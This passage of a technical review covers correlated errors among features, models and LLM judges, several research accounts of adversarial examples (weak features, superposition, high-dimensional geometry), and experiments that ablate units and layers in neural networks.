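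On inputs that most programmers get wrong, however, adding versions makes the majority more likely to be wrong. With many versions, the vote is almost always right on inputs with θ below one half and almost always wrong on inputs with θ above it. The failure rate therefore approaches the share of inputs with θ above one half, plus half the share with θ exactly one half.

The same reasoning applies to a single network if we let θ(x) be the share of its features that are wrong on input x. With equal weights, the network is wrong exactly when θ(x) is above one half. For 101 independent features that are each right 60% of the time, θ(x) is typically within about 5 points of 40%. With a correlation of 0.1 between features, the typical deviation is about 16 points, so the network is wrong on many more inputs.

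*Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* extends Eckhardt and Lee's model to versions deliberately written by different methods. It shows that this variety can lower the chance of joint failure, because an input that is hard for one method need not be hard for another. For a network, the equivalent of a different method is a second cue, such as the bobcat's outline.

### Do separate models make the same mistakes?

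Researchers have measured shared errors between whole models much more often than between features inside a single model. Developers pool models for the same reason that a network pools features, both when they defend against attacks and when they use several reward models (systems that score another model's outputs) together.

Two accurate models agree often even if their errors are unrelated. If each is right 90% of the time, chance alone makes them both right or both wrong on 82% of inputs. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, therefore measured "error consistency":

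κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Here agreement means being right or wrong on the same inputs. A value of 0 means the overlap expected by chance, and 1 means complete overlap. Geirhos and his co-authors compared people with sixteen standard image networks on line drawings, silhouettes and pictures that combined one object's shape with another's texture.

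On the pictures with conflicting shape and texture, pairs of people had an average consistency of 0.33, while people and ResNet-50, a standard network, had only 0.07. ResNet-50 and the brain-inspired CORnet-S reached 0.71, despite their quite different designs. The highest value in the study, 0.79, came from two networks from different design families, one with 18 layers and the other with 121. Many of these images differed from the training photographs, so the result applies directly to edge cases, where different networks tended to make errors on the same unfamiliar pictures. However, the networks had all trained on the same photographs, which is itself a common cause of shared errors. The networks are also old, and later work by some of the same researchers found that networks trained on more data make errors somewhat more like people's.

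Language models show a similar pattern. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Among 71 models on questions with four options, this happened 60% of the time on average, against 33% for random guesses among the wrong options. Among 349 models on another set of questions, most with ten options, it was 42% against 13%. Models from the same company agreed more. More accurate models also agreed more, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

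Random guessing is a weak baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and people would cluster on them too. But a tempting wrong answer is the sort of common cause that makes voting fail. Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which 20 firms each interview the top quarter of applicants. With random rankings, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a language model picked at random, about 20% got none. Some of these shared rejections are justified, because some applicants fit the job badly.

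Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, refined error consistency, which counts two models as agreeing when both are wrong, even if they give different wrong answers. Their measure compares the models' answers and the probabilities assigned to them, then subtracts the agreement expected from each model's accuracy. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared only models from different developers within each group. Mistakes were more similar in the more capable groups. Question difficulty explains little of this trend, because although more capable models may get only the hardest questions wrong, similarity rose only slightly on harder questions.

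Two papers put these correlations into the formula for the effective number. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt to judge product labels for online shops. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.36, which makes them worth about 2.6 independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how one sentence relates to another. It found that they were worth 2.0 to 2.5 independent judges, and that adding judges beyond the fifth brought almost no benefit.

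*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 among GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini when they forecast real events, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. At 0.77, three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. Part of that correlation must come from events that no forecaster could have foreseen, which push everyone's error in the same direction.

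Pooling can still be worthwhile. The *SynthAVE* panel beat every one of its members. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), however, a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best model alone was right on 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions. When models were wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Correlated errors only partly explain why the vote did worse, because an equal vote also lets weak models outvote a strong one. Chen tried all 455 groups of three from a pool of 15 models, and on average voting did worse than the best member. When Chen matched the models for accuracy, a varied group did slightly better than repeated samples from the single best model.

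Chen also counted how often every model fails. Of 330 mathematics problems, 17 (5.2%) defeated all 67 models in a pool that ran from small open models to the leading systems of mid-2026. A model fitted to all the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. Chen attributes the excess to a common cause and describes it with a simple formula. If a share π of questions defeats everyone and each of m models otherwise errs independently with probability α, then

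P(all wrong) = π + (1 − π)·αᵐ

The second term vanishes as m grows, leaving π. Seventeen problems is a small number, so the 95% interval is wide, from 3.0% to 8.1%. A mistake in the answer key would also count against every model. The older *MMLU-Pro* test shows a similar floor. All 37 models in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) missed the same 160 of *MMLU-Pro*'s more than 12,000 questions, often with the same wrong answer.

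The format of a question also affects how often all models fail together. Among 130 multiple-choice science questions, Chen found none that all 52 models got wrong, because in a large group at least one model is likely to pick the right option by luck. When Chen removed the options from 79 of the science questions and asked for written answers, there were ten that every model got wrong. Features that can only vote yes or no resemble the multiple-choice case. Even if at least one of them is right on every input, that is almost no evidence that the majority will be right.

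### From models to features

Shared errors between models don't show how many features any one of them uses. Geirhos and colleagues make a comparison with sorting a list, where two programs can use entirely different procedures and produce the same output every time. Similar errors are therefore necessary but not sufficient for two systems to share a strategy. Two networks that fail on the same night-time photographs might both depend on one feature, or each might use a hundred features that darkness disables together.

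Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, looked one step further inside. They asked pairs of language models, drawn from 15, whether certain statements were true. They also trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to answer the same question. If two judges wrongly accept false statements with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, then both accept the same false statement with probability

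p₁p₂ + ρ·√[p₁(1 − p₁)·p₂(1 − p₂)]

Two methods with error rates of 10% and 5% are both wrong 0.5% of the time if their errors are independent, but 2.3% of the time if their errors have a correlation of 0.28. In the experiments, the average correlation between errors was 0.25 for the models' stated answers and 0.28 for the probes. Pairs of probes both accepted 9.1% of false statements, compared with 13.3% for pairs of stated answers, but only because each probe was more accurate. Probing the activations instead of using the stated answers did not make the errors more independent.

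Pairing models from different families helped little. With one type of probe, it lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 but reduced shared mistakes only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, shared mistakes rose slightly.

These correlations are between models, whereas a probe combines many features of one model into a single prediction. They still make independence within a network less plausible. If networks with different designs and developers err on the same inputs, some of the causes must lie in what they share, such as the training data or the inputs themselves. The features of a single network share all of that as well as its earlier layers, so an error in an early layer can affect every feature that depends on it.

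Training could, however, make the features' errors less correlated. It adjusts all the features of a network together to reduce their combined error, so one feature may learn to correct another. Even a slightly negative average correlation would raise the effective number a good deal. Separately trained models are not adjusted to correct each other's errors, so the correlation between two models could be higher or lower than the correlation between two features within either model.

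Low agreement between models would not prove that the features inside each model fail independently either. If one network recognised bobcats only by their coats and another only by their outlines, they would make quite different mistakes, even if all the features inside each network failed together.

Most of these studies of language models also used ordinary test questions. A shift in conditions can introduce a new common cause of error, so a correlation measured beforehand may be far too low. Researchers testing this directly on unusual inputs would have to report how many features each input misleads, because an average correlation could easily hide shared failures. For example, 101 features might err independently and be right 60% of the time, except on one input in twenty, where a common cause makes them all wrong. The correlation between any two of them would be only 0.07.

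## How small changes to many features add up

Features that make independent errors on ordinary inputs can still fail together if something pushes each of them slightly towards the wrong answer. Each push may be too small to notice, but in a network that sums its features, the pushes add up. A concept that depends on ten thousand weak features can therefore be easier to disrupt than one that depends on a single good feature.

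### Tiny changes that point the same way

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the best-known account of this effect. It argues that adversarial examples arise because deep networks are too linear, whereas earlier explanations had blamed the networks' extreme nonlinearity.

Suppose a score is a weighted sum of n inputs, and an attacker may change each input by at most ε. The most damaging choice moves every input by the full ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight. If the weights have an average size of m, the score changes by

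ε|w₁| + ε|w₂| + … + ε|wₙ| = εmn

The limit on the change to each input stays the same as n grows, but the largest possible effect on the score grows in proportion to n. A colour image 224 pixels square has 150,528 values, which a computer usually stores in steps of 1/255 of the full range. Moving every value by one step in the direction that raises the score changes it by about 590m, as much as moving 590 values of average weight across their full range. If the steps had random signs instead, their effects would mostly cancel, and with weights of equal size the score would typically change by only 1.5m. The worst possible change therefore has √n, or nearly 390, times the typical effect of random noise.

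The account also suggests an attack that takes little computation. The attacker calculates how the network's error responds to each pixel, then moves every pixel by ε in the direction that increases the error. Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on handwritten digits, with changes of a quarter of the brightness range, which left the digits readable. A linear classifier that misclassified 1.6% of the original 3s and 7s misclassified 99% of the altered ones. A deeper network that classified all ten digits got 89.4% of the altered images wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Training that network on digits with random noise of the same size barely helped, because such noise has almost no effect on the sum.

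The algebra is exact only for linear classifiers. For deep networks, the evidence is weaker because it rests on the success of an attack based on a linear approximation. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the approximation directly, using the fact that many networks consist of pieces that are each exactly linear. The path between an image and its altered version crossed many pieces, and more than a path in a random direction did. This refutes a strict reading of the account, which requires both images to lie on the same piece, but small changes can still add up across many pieces as long as the slopes mostly agree.

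### One strong cue and ten thousand weak ones

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, built a model in which one can calculate the whole effect. Each input has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and two sorts of feature:

x₁ = y with probability p, and −y otherwise

x₂, …, x_{d+1} = independent draws from a bell curve with mean ηy and standard deviation 1

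The first feature is a strong cue that is right 95% of the time if p is 0.95. The other d features are weak, because their mean η is tiny compared with their random spread. They are also independent given the label, which is the central assumption of the argument from many features.

A weak feature with a mean of 0.03 has the correct sign only 51.2% of the time. The average of 10,000 such features has the same mean, but its standard deviation is 1/√10,000, or 0.01. Its mean is therefore three standard deviations on the correct side of zero, so the average has the correct sign about 99.9% of the time and is much more accurate than the strong cue.

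If an attacker moves every feature by 0.06 towards the wrong answer, the average shifts to three standard deviations on the wrong side and gives the wrong answer about 99.9% of the time. The change in each weak feature is only 6% of its usual random spread. The strong cue moves from 1 to 0.94 and keeps its sign.

| Shift of every feature | One weak feature is right | Average of 10,000 is right | Strong cue is right |
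|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51.2% | 99.9% | 95% |
| 0.01 | 50.8% | 97.7% | 95% |
| 0.02 | 50.4% | 84.1% | 95% |
| 0.03 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 95% |
| 0.04 | 49.6% | 15.9% | 95% |
| 0.06 | 48.8% | 0.1% | 95% |

This failure is abrupt. The same arithmetic applies to a large jury when each member's chance of being right falls from just above one half to just below it. Random changes of the same size would have no noticeable effect, because they would typically move the average by only 0.0006.

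As with the jury, adding features of the same strength makes accuracy fall more steeply. More features also let a classifier reach the same accuracy when each feature is weaker. A classifier using a million features with a mean of 0.003 is right 99.9% of the time too, but shifting each mean by 0.006 toward the wrong answer makes it wrong that often instead.

Could a cleverer classifier combine the strong cue with the weak features and be both accurate and safe? Tsipras and colleagues proved that in this model it can't. If a classifier is right on at least a share 1 − δ of ordinary inputs, and the attacker may move each feature by 2η or more, then

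accuracy under attack ≤ δ · p / (1 − p)

When p is 0.95, p/(1 − p) is 19. A classifier that is right on 99% of ordinary inputs can then be right on at most 19% of inputs under attack, and one that is right on 96% of ordinary inputs can be right on at most 76% under attack.

On ordinary inputs, the strong cue and the weak features disagree about 5% of the time, because the strong cue is wrong that often and the weak features are nearly always right. Following the strong cue in these cases is nearly always an error, so a classifier with a 1% error rate can do so in at most about a fifth of them. After the attack, the weak features look exactly like those of the opposite class, so they disagree with the strong cue on about 95% of inputs, and the strong cue is now right. The classifier can't distinguish these disagreements from the ordinary ones, so it still follows the strong cue in at most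 about a fifth of them, which is 19% of all inputs.

Changing the training goal would help, but adding data would not, because the most accurate possible classifier on ordinary inputs relies on the weak features. A second theorem assumes slightly stronger weak features (a mean of 0.04 in the example) and shows that a standard method for learning linear classifiers produces one that is more than 99% accurate on ordinary inputs but less than 1% accurate under attack. Adversarial training, which minimises errors on attacked inputs instead, produces a classifier that uses the strong cue and is right with probability p in both conditions. The model also explains why one attack can fool many classifiers, since those that learn from the same kind of data all rely on the same weak features.

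Two of the model's assumptions may not hold for photographs. The first is that no evidence is both reliable and hard to disturb. People recognise most objects accurately and aren't fooled by these attacks, which suggests that photographs do contain such evidence. The second is that the attacker can change each feature independently. An attacker of an image network controls only the pixels, and a change that pushes one feature towards the wrong answer might push another towards the right one.

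Some evidence from real images fits the model. On handwritten digits, Tsipras and colleagues found that a standard linear classifier gave weight even to weakly predictive features, while an adversarially trained one gave none to features below a certain strength. Letting a standard classifier use more of the weak features raised its ordinary accuracy and lowered its accuracy under attack. In *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, Goh (2019) studied linear features that distinguish photographs of trucks from those of frogs. None of the basic features was both highly predictive and easy to disturb, but adding up many weak, easily disturbed ones produced a feature that was both. Goh also pointed out that mixing one good feature with one useless, easily disturbed feature gives a result that looks the same, so finding such a feature doesn't show that it came from many weak ones.

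### When training chooses the fragile solution

In the model of Tsipras and colleagues, the data force a choice between accuracy and robustness. *Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) proves that training can lead to poor robustness even when the data don't force that choice.

Li and colleagues analysed two-layer networks trained on inputs that form k separate clusters. Each of the two classes contains several clusters, as "vehicle" might contain cars, ships and aeroplanes. The cluster centres are at right angles to one another and lie √d from the origin, where d is the number of input dimensions. A network with one unit for each cluster would classify nearly every input correctly and withstand changes of a size proportional to √d. But gradient descent, the standard training method, doesn't produce this network. Instead, each unit learns to respond to an average of the cluster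 centres, and changes of a size proportional to √(d/k) are enough to make the network misclassify inputs. With 100 clusters, these changes are ten times smaller than those the first network could withstand, ignoring constant factors.

The robust solution is close to a local code, and the fragile one is more distributed. When Li and colleagues gave the network a label for each cluster, it learned the clusters separately and became robust. Their experiments with handwritten digits and small photographs showed the same pattern, although the proof covers only their artificial clusters.

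### Features that share directions

Small changes can also add up through superposition. A layer is in superposition if it represents more features than it has dimensions and the network can still recover each feature approximately. A layer with n dimensions can have only n directions at right angles to each other, so some of the feature directions must overlap.

Suppose feature i has activity aᵢ and a direction vᵢ of length 1. The layer's activity is the sum of all the features, each multiplied by its direction:

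h = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + a_Mv_M

To read feature j, the network measures how far h extends along vⱼ. Since vⱼ·vⱼ = 1, the result is

vⱼ·h = aⱼ + Σ_{i≠j} aᵢ(vᵢ·vⱼ)

The first term is the feature's real activity. The second is interference, the false signal from every other active feature whose direction overlaps with vⱼ.

Interference is small on ordinary inputs because few features are active at once. In a layer with 400 dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by about 0.05. If nine other features are fully active, their contributions partly cancel and add up to about 0.15, which the network can filter out with a threshold. But an attacker can change 200 other features in the same layer by only 0.1 each, always in the direction that adds to the interference. Even if none of those features are evidence for the concept, together they produce 200 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 1, the same signal as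 the real feature at full strength.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues demonstrated this in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), using small networks that compress a list of features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct it. The networks' vulnerability to adversarial attack more than tripled as superposition formed. More data would not necessarily remove the weakness, because superposition can remain the best solution for features that are rarely active. Elhage and colleagues were reluctant to say how far superposition explains adversarial examples in practice.

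Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argued that superposition may be the main explanation for adversarial examples. They trained 30 small networks to pass 100 features through 20 dimensions, and varied how often the features were active, since rarer features encourage more superposition. Vulnerability rose with the number of features per dimension, apart from a dip where the features had arranged themselves in pairs pointing in opposite directions. They also ran the reverse experiment, and found that networks trained on a mixture of ordinary and attacked inputs packed fewer features into each dimension. In these toy networks, then, changing either superposition or robustness changes the other. But the amount of superposition doesn't fully determine robustness, because some networks were more robust than others with a similar amount.

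Gorton and Lewis could run only the second experiment on ResNet18, a real image network, and only indirectly, because nobody knows the network's true features or can count how many share a dimension. They used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that try to rebuild a layer's activity from a few learned features at a time. The autoencoders worked better on versions of ResNet18 trained against stronger attacks, which Gorton and Lewis took as a sign of less superposition. They could think of no other explanation, but adversarial training changes a network in many ways, and some of the other changes might also make its activity easier to rebuild.

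They also counted how many autoencoder features an image activates. In the last layer, a strong multi-step attack raised the average from 126 to 351, while a one-step attack raised it only to 128. Interference would explain the larger rise, but images unlike the autoencoder's training data might activate extra features for other reasons.

In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) gave the same toy network 30 strong features and 70 weak ones to see which of them adversarial training removes. The adversarially trained networks dropped exactly the 70 weak features at every setting, including two settings in which standard training kept all 100. The robust classifier of Tsipras and colleagues similarly ignores the weak features. Elimadi's result is less surprising than it sounds, because the strong features were 30 times as large as the weak ones and a typical attack was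 several times larger than the highest value a weak feature could take.

### Predicting the attack from the geometry

If attacks exploit interference, someone who knows the features' directions should be able to predict what an attack will look like. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested this first on an artificial task. Each input contains separate evidence for each of k classes, and the right answer is the class with the most total evidence. A linear network must compress the evidence into m dimensions, where m is smaller than k. Because the right answer can be found by simple sums, the researchers could verify that an attack had changed the network's answer but not the correct one.

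Suppose the attacker wants the network to switch from class s to class t. Let w_s and w_t be the directions in which the network reads the two classes, and let W be the matrix that maps the input to the m dimensions. A change δ in the input alters the gap between the two scores by

(w_t − w_s)·Wδ

For a δ of fixed length, this is largest when δ points along Wᵀ(w_t − w_s). The best attack therefore changes the evidence for every class whose direction overlaps with w_t − w_s, even if the class is unrelated to s or t.

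Attacks found by an ordinary search closely matched the prediction. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and about 0 for random ones, was 0.97 with 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30. Part of this agreement follows from the algebra, since the search in a linear network roughly follows the slope the formula describes. Removing the superposition was a better test. With as many dimensions as classes, the network was still linear, but 1,000 attempts produced no successful attack, because any change large enough to alter the network's answer also altered the correct answer. When the researchers kept one class's direction at right angles to the rest, attacks between the other classes did not change the evidence for that class.

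The same geometry explains why an attack on one network may work on another. Stevinson and colleagues proved that two networks whose features differ only by a rotation have the same best attacks. They also varied how the evidence for different classes occurred together in the training data. When the classes were unrelated, networks trained from different starting points arranged their features differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When classes came in linked pairs, 33% did. A pattern linking all the classes made the networks arrange their features almost identically, and 98% of attacks transferred. Similar training data can thus give separately trained networks the same weak points, which may be one cause of the errors that models share.

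For a more realistic test, they trained vision transformers on photographs, with a narrow layer before the final decision. Using only the weights of the final step, they predicted how an attack from one class to another would affect the scores of the other classes. For example, an attack that made the model classify a truck as a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship". With ten classes and a 2-dimensional layer, the correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.89. With 10 dimensions, it fell to 0.16. For a hundred classes, it fell from 0.61 with 20 dimensions to 0.34 with 100.

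The narrowest of these networks classified only 58.7% of ordinary images correctly, compared with 89.3% for the widest. But the effect also appeared without a narrow layer. Raising weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, reduced the number of dimensions the network effectively used from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

These correlations measure the shape of successful attacks, not how easily attacks succeed. Attacks still worked on the networks where the correlation was 0.16, so something other than overlap in the final layer must have made them possible. Stevinson and colleagues therefore claim that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for vulnerability. An attack exploits whichever weakness needs the smallest change. Superposition may matter most in networks short of capacity.

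### A small set of errors can lie near almost everything

The arguments so far depend on how a network represents its evidence. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) proves a result for any classifier, provided the data have a particular shape. The inputs lie on two concentric spheres in n dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the task is to tell which sphere a point is on.

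If a classifier is right on a share p of the inner sphere, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(p) / √n

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a bell curve lies. For 99% accuracy it is 2.33. In 500 dimensions, the average distance to an error is then at most about 0.10, although two random points on the sphere are typically 1.4 apart.

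For a given error rate, errors on a sphere are furthest from the other points when they form a single round cap. On an ordinary globe, a cap covering 1% of the surface starts 98% of the way from the centre to the pole. In 500 dimensions, a cap covering 1% of the surface starts only about 10% of the way to the pole, because almost all of the sphere's surface lies near its equator. Most points are therefore close to the cap's edge. Doubling the average distance to an error would require cutting the error rate from one in a hundred to fewer than two in a million.

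Gilmer and colleagues trained a network on 50 million points in 500 dimensions. It made no mistakes on 20 million test points, yet a search found errors at an average distance of just 0.18. In 60 more networks of three designs, the distance to the nearest error was close to the largest possible in theory, given each network's error rate.

One of these designs shows how wrong components can add up to right answers. The network computes

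score = α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² − 1

where the z's are the point's coordinates after a rotation. On the inner sphere the squares add up to 1, so the sum is a weighted average of the α's. The network is right about every possible point only if all the α's lie between 0.59 and 1. After training on a million points, 325 of the 500 were outside that range, but the estimated error rate was around one in a hundred billion billion. A typical point draws on all 500 coordinates, so the α's that are too high and too low cancel out. An attacker can find a point that relies mostly on those that are too high. With unlimited training data, the same design learned 500 correct α's and had no adversarial examples, so high dimension alone doesn't make errors inevitable.

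### Errors under noise and errors under attack

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, carried this reasoning over to photographs. They added random noise of standard deviation σ to every value in an image and measured the share μ of noisy copies that a network got wrong. If the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat, the distance from the clean image to the nearest error is exactly

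distance = −σ·Φ⁻¹(μ)

When σ is 0.1 and the network gets 1% of noisy copies wrong, the distance from the original image to the nearest error is 0.23. For an image with 3,072 values, the noisy copies are typically about 5.5 away, so the nearest error is about 24 times closer than they are.

Real boundaries aren't flat, so Ford and colleagues compared the formula with the nearest errors a search could find in networks trained on two collections of photographs. For most images, the distance to the nearest error found was close to the prediction. For one photograph, the formula predicted a distance of 0.246 to the nearest error of a particular kind, and the search found one at 0.189. But a search for any wrong answer found one at only 0.024, so the formula can greatly overestimate how far a single image is from an error.

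A theorem that holds for a boundary of any shape implies that if at least 1% of noisy copies are errors, at least half of the noisy copies lie within 2.33σ of an error, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. The theorem applies only to the noisy copies, so the evidence for a link to clean images comes from the experiments. In at least one exception, adversarial training made a digit classifier resist small changes without improving its performance under noise.

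### Do real images leave any choice?

Photographs don't fill a sphere evenly, so the theorem about spheres might not limit what a network can achieve on them. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1% of handwritten digits at an average distance of 6.59. A real network with a 0.7% error rate had errors at an average distance of 1.3, far closer than the geometry of the data requires. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) estimated the limits for digits and small photographs and found that the best robustly trained networks also fell well short of those limits in most settings. *From Approximation to Emergence* also says that the sphere argument probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples by itself. The rest of the explanation has to come from what networks learn, such as a reliance on weak features or the way features share directions.

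Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, measured how much of image space a network assigns to one concept. They started from random static, adjusted it until a network was more than 90% confident that it showed a given concept, such as a cat, and repeated this many times. For small images with 3,072 values, the results varied along about 3,060 dimensions, while real photographs of one class vary along only 10 to 20. Some of the variation in the results must come from the random starting points, but the search's success from so many of them suggests that a region the network classifies as "cat" lies near almost any patch of static.

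Salvatore and colleagues used a simplified model in which each concept's region is an ellipsoid. They calculated that the squared distance from a random image to the region falls from about 500 to about 50 as the region grows from a few dimensions to all 3,072. Across 18 trained networks, those with lower-dimensional regions were more robust, as the model predicts, though this correlation doesn't establish which causes which. Even the most robust networks had regions with far more dimensions than the real photographs. The researchers also tested CLIP, which scores how well an image matches a text. The images it matched strongly to "a photo of a bedroom" varied along more than 135,000 of 150,528 dimensions, and so did the images it matched to a string of random letters.

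## Experiments that damage networks from inside

The idea of graceful degradation came from experiments that damage the network and leave its input unchanged. Since Hinton and colleagues removed one unit from their spelling network, researchers have deleted units, connections and whole layers from networks of nearly every size. Most of these networks withstand a good deal of random damage, but removing a single carefully chosen parameter makes some of them collapse.

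### Simulated brain damage

Connectionist models are small neural networks that psychologists build to test theories of the mind. If a damaged model makes the same mistakes as people with a particular brain injury, that supports the theory. *On Simulating Neural Damage in Connectionist Networks* (Guest, Caso and Cooper, 2020) surveys these studies and identifies five ways to simulate damage: cutting connections, adding noise to their weights, removing units, adding noise to the units' activity, and shrinking all the weights by the same factor.

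The way a network is damaged can affect which objects it has most trouble naming. In 2007, Lambon Ralph and colleagues described a network that linked the names, appearance and descriptions of objects through a shared central layer. Cutting connections made it about equally bad at naming animals and man-made objects, as in patients with semantic dementia. Adding noise to the weights impaired its naming of animals more, as in patients with a form of encephalitis. Earlier studies had suggested that the method hardly mattered. In 1993, Plaut and Shallice damaged a model of reading in three ways and found equivalent impairments, and many later researchers used only one method.

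Guest and colleagues tried to replicate this with two training sets, each of 48 objects described by 216 yes-or-no features. They trained 20 networks on each set and damaged every network ten times at each level of severity. The networks trained on one set reproduced the 2007 result. In those trained on the other, cutting connections hurt the naming of man-made objects slightly more than that of animals, although the two sets had a very similar structure. The type of damage and fine details of the training data can therefore affect which concepts a distributed network loses first. In a second model, which learned routine sequences of actions, four of the five damage methods had equivalent effects, and the exception was shrinking the weights.

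Naming got worse as damage increased, but the whole decline could occur within a narrow range of damage. When Guest and colleagues multiplied every weight in the object network by the same factor, naming stayed at its best for factors above 0.75 and at its worst for factors below 0.55.

Jarne and Laje (2019), in *Graceful degradation of recurrent neural networks as a function of network size*, damaged ten recurrent networks, whose units feed their activity back to one another. Each network had 50 units with 2,500 connections between them, and had learned to switch its output on only when two signals arrived together. They cut the weakest connections first, which ought to do the least harm. The output had deteriorated by the time 14% of the connections were gone, and the networks stopped working at 20%. Despite the paper's title, this looks closer to abrupt failure, since 80% of the connections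 were still in place.

### Deleting units from deep networks

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues ran the best-known deletion experiments on deep networks, described in *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018). They used three image classifiers, ranging from a small one for handwritten digits to a 50-layer one for photographs. In each, they set increasing numbers of units to zero in random order and measured accuracy as they went, repeating this with ten different orders.

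How quickly accuracy fell depended on what the network had learned. Networks trained on images with shuffled labels, which they could only memorise, were much more sensitive to deletion. Morcos and colleagues also trained 200 networks of one design on the same correctly labelled photographs, and the five that did best on new images withstood deletion better than the five that did worst. Across 192 networks with varied training settings, resistance to deletion had a rank correlation of 0.91 with accuracy on new images. Networks that have learned a general rule thus seem to depend less on any one unit.

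Units that responded mainly to one class were no more important than the rest. The correlation between a unit's selectivity and the harm done by deleting it was only 0.1 in the digit network and −0.43 in the network for small photographs. One would expect this of a distributed representation.

Dropout, a training method that switches off a random share of the units at each step, should make a network even less dependent on single units. Morcos and colleagues trained digit networks with dropout rates of 10%, 20% and 30%. The networks lost hardly any accuracy until the share of deleted units reached the dropout rate. Soon after that, networks that had memorised shuffled labels began to fail, while networks trained on correct labels held up well at all three rates. Morcos and colleagues suggest that a network that memorises makes just enough copies of each piece of information to survive the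 dropout used in training. A network that loses little accuracy when a few units are deleted may therefore still fail when more are deleted.

*Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, the study in which a random fifth of a layer's units did nearly as well as the whole layer, examined 30 trained networks. The number of units needed varied a lot by task. In one network with 2,048 units in its final layer, reaching 90% of the full layer's accuracy took a random tenth of the units for photographs in ten classes, half for photographs in a hundred classes, and four-fifths for photographs of 102 kinds of flower. The redundancy also depended on the layer being wide. A version of the network with only eight units in that layer needed nearly all of them.

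The researchers trained a new classifier for each subset of units, so their experiment shows that the information survives in the subset. The original network might still fail if it lost the other units, because nothing would readjust its weights. Removing units reduced accuracy mostly in a few classes, so a small average drop could hide a large drop for a particular class.

Almost any subset works because different subsets represent images in very similar ways. The researchers compared random subsets, each containing a fifth of one layer's units, and found a similarity of about 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each subset captured most of the main directions in which the layer's activity varied. The units can therefore substitute well for one another but, like the groups of units that Doimo and colleagues found, can't correct a mistake they share.

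### Removing whole layers

In most modern networks, each layer adds its output to a running total that all later layers can use, so information can bypass a missing layer. Earlier research summarised in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) found that such networks behave like collections of shorter networks, so removing one block of layers does little harm.

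Larger cuts do more damage. *PIP* (2025) removed the layers that seemed least necessary from OPT, a family of language models from 2022. It measured the damage by perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely next words that would leave the model just as uncertain.

| Layers removed | OPT-1.3B | OPT-2.7B | OPT-6.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.9 | 15.2 | 13.2 |
| 12.5% | 20.4 | 19.5 | 15.6 |
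| 21–22% | 38.7 | 25.0 | 19.8 |
| 29–31% | 98.9 | 44.6 | 35.3 |

The harm accelerates as more layers are removed. In the smallest model, removing the first eighth of the layers raised perplexity by about a fifth, while increasing the share removed from 21% to 29% more than doubled it. The largest of the three models degraded much less.

A network tolerates damage better if it is retrained afterwards. *Large Language Models Are Overparameterized Text Encoders* (2024) removed between 10% and 90% of several models' layers, then retrained the rest to represent the meaning of texts. Removing 30–50% had little effect on performance, but performance dropped sharply once a model had about a billion parameters or fewer left. The size of the remaining model mattered more than the share removed. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*,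 describe a similar threshold from earlier work on deleting individual weights. Engineers could remove the smallest 30–50% of weights without retraining, but beyond some point performance collapsed quickly.

Later layers can also make up for damage to earlier ones. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) describes a well-studied task in which a language model must identify which person in a sentence received something. When researchers delete the components that copy the right name to the output, backup components take over, and components that normally suppress the name do so less strongly. A study of another language model, Chinchilla, called this kind of compensation the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads.

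*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* tested whether later layers in an image network compensate for a missing block just because their input has been disturbed. It compared removing a block with making changes of the same size that were unrelated to what the block computed. Compensation depended on the content of the missing block, and the size of the disturbance didn't explain it.

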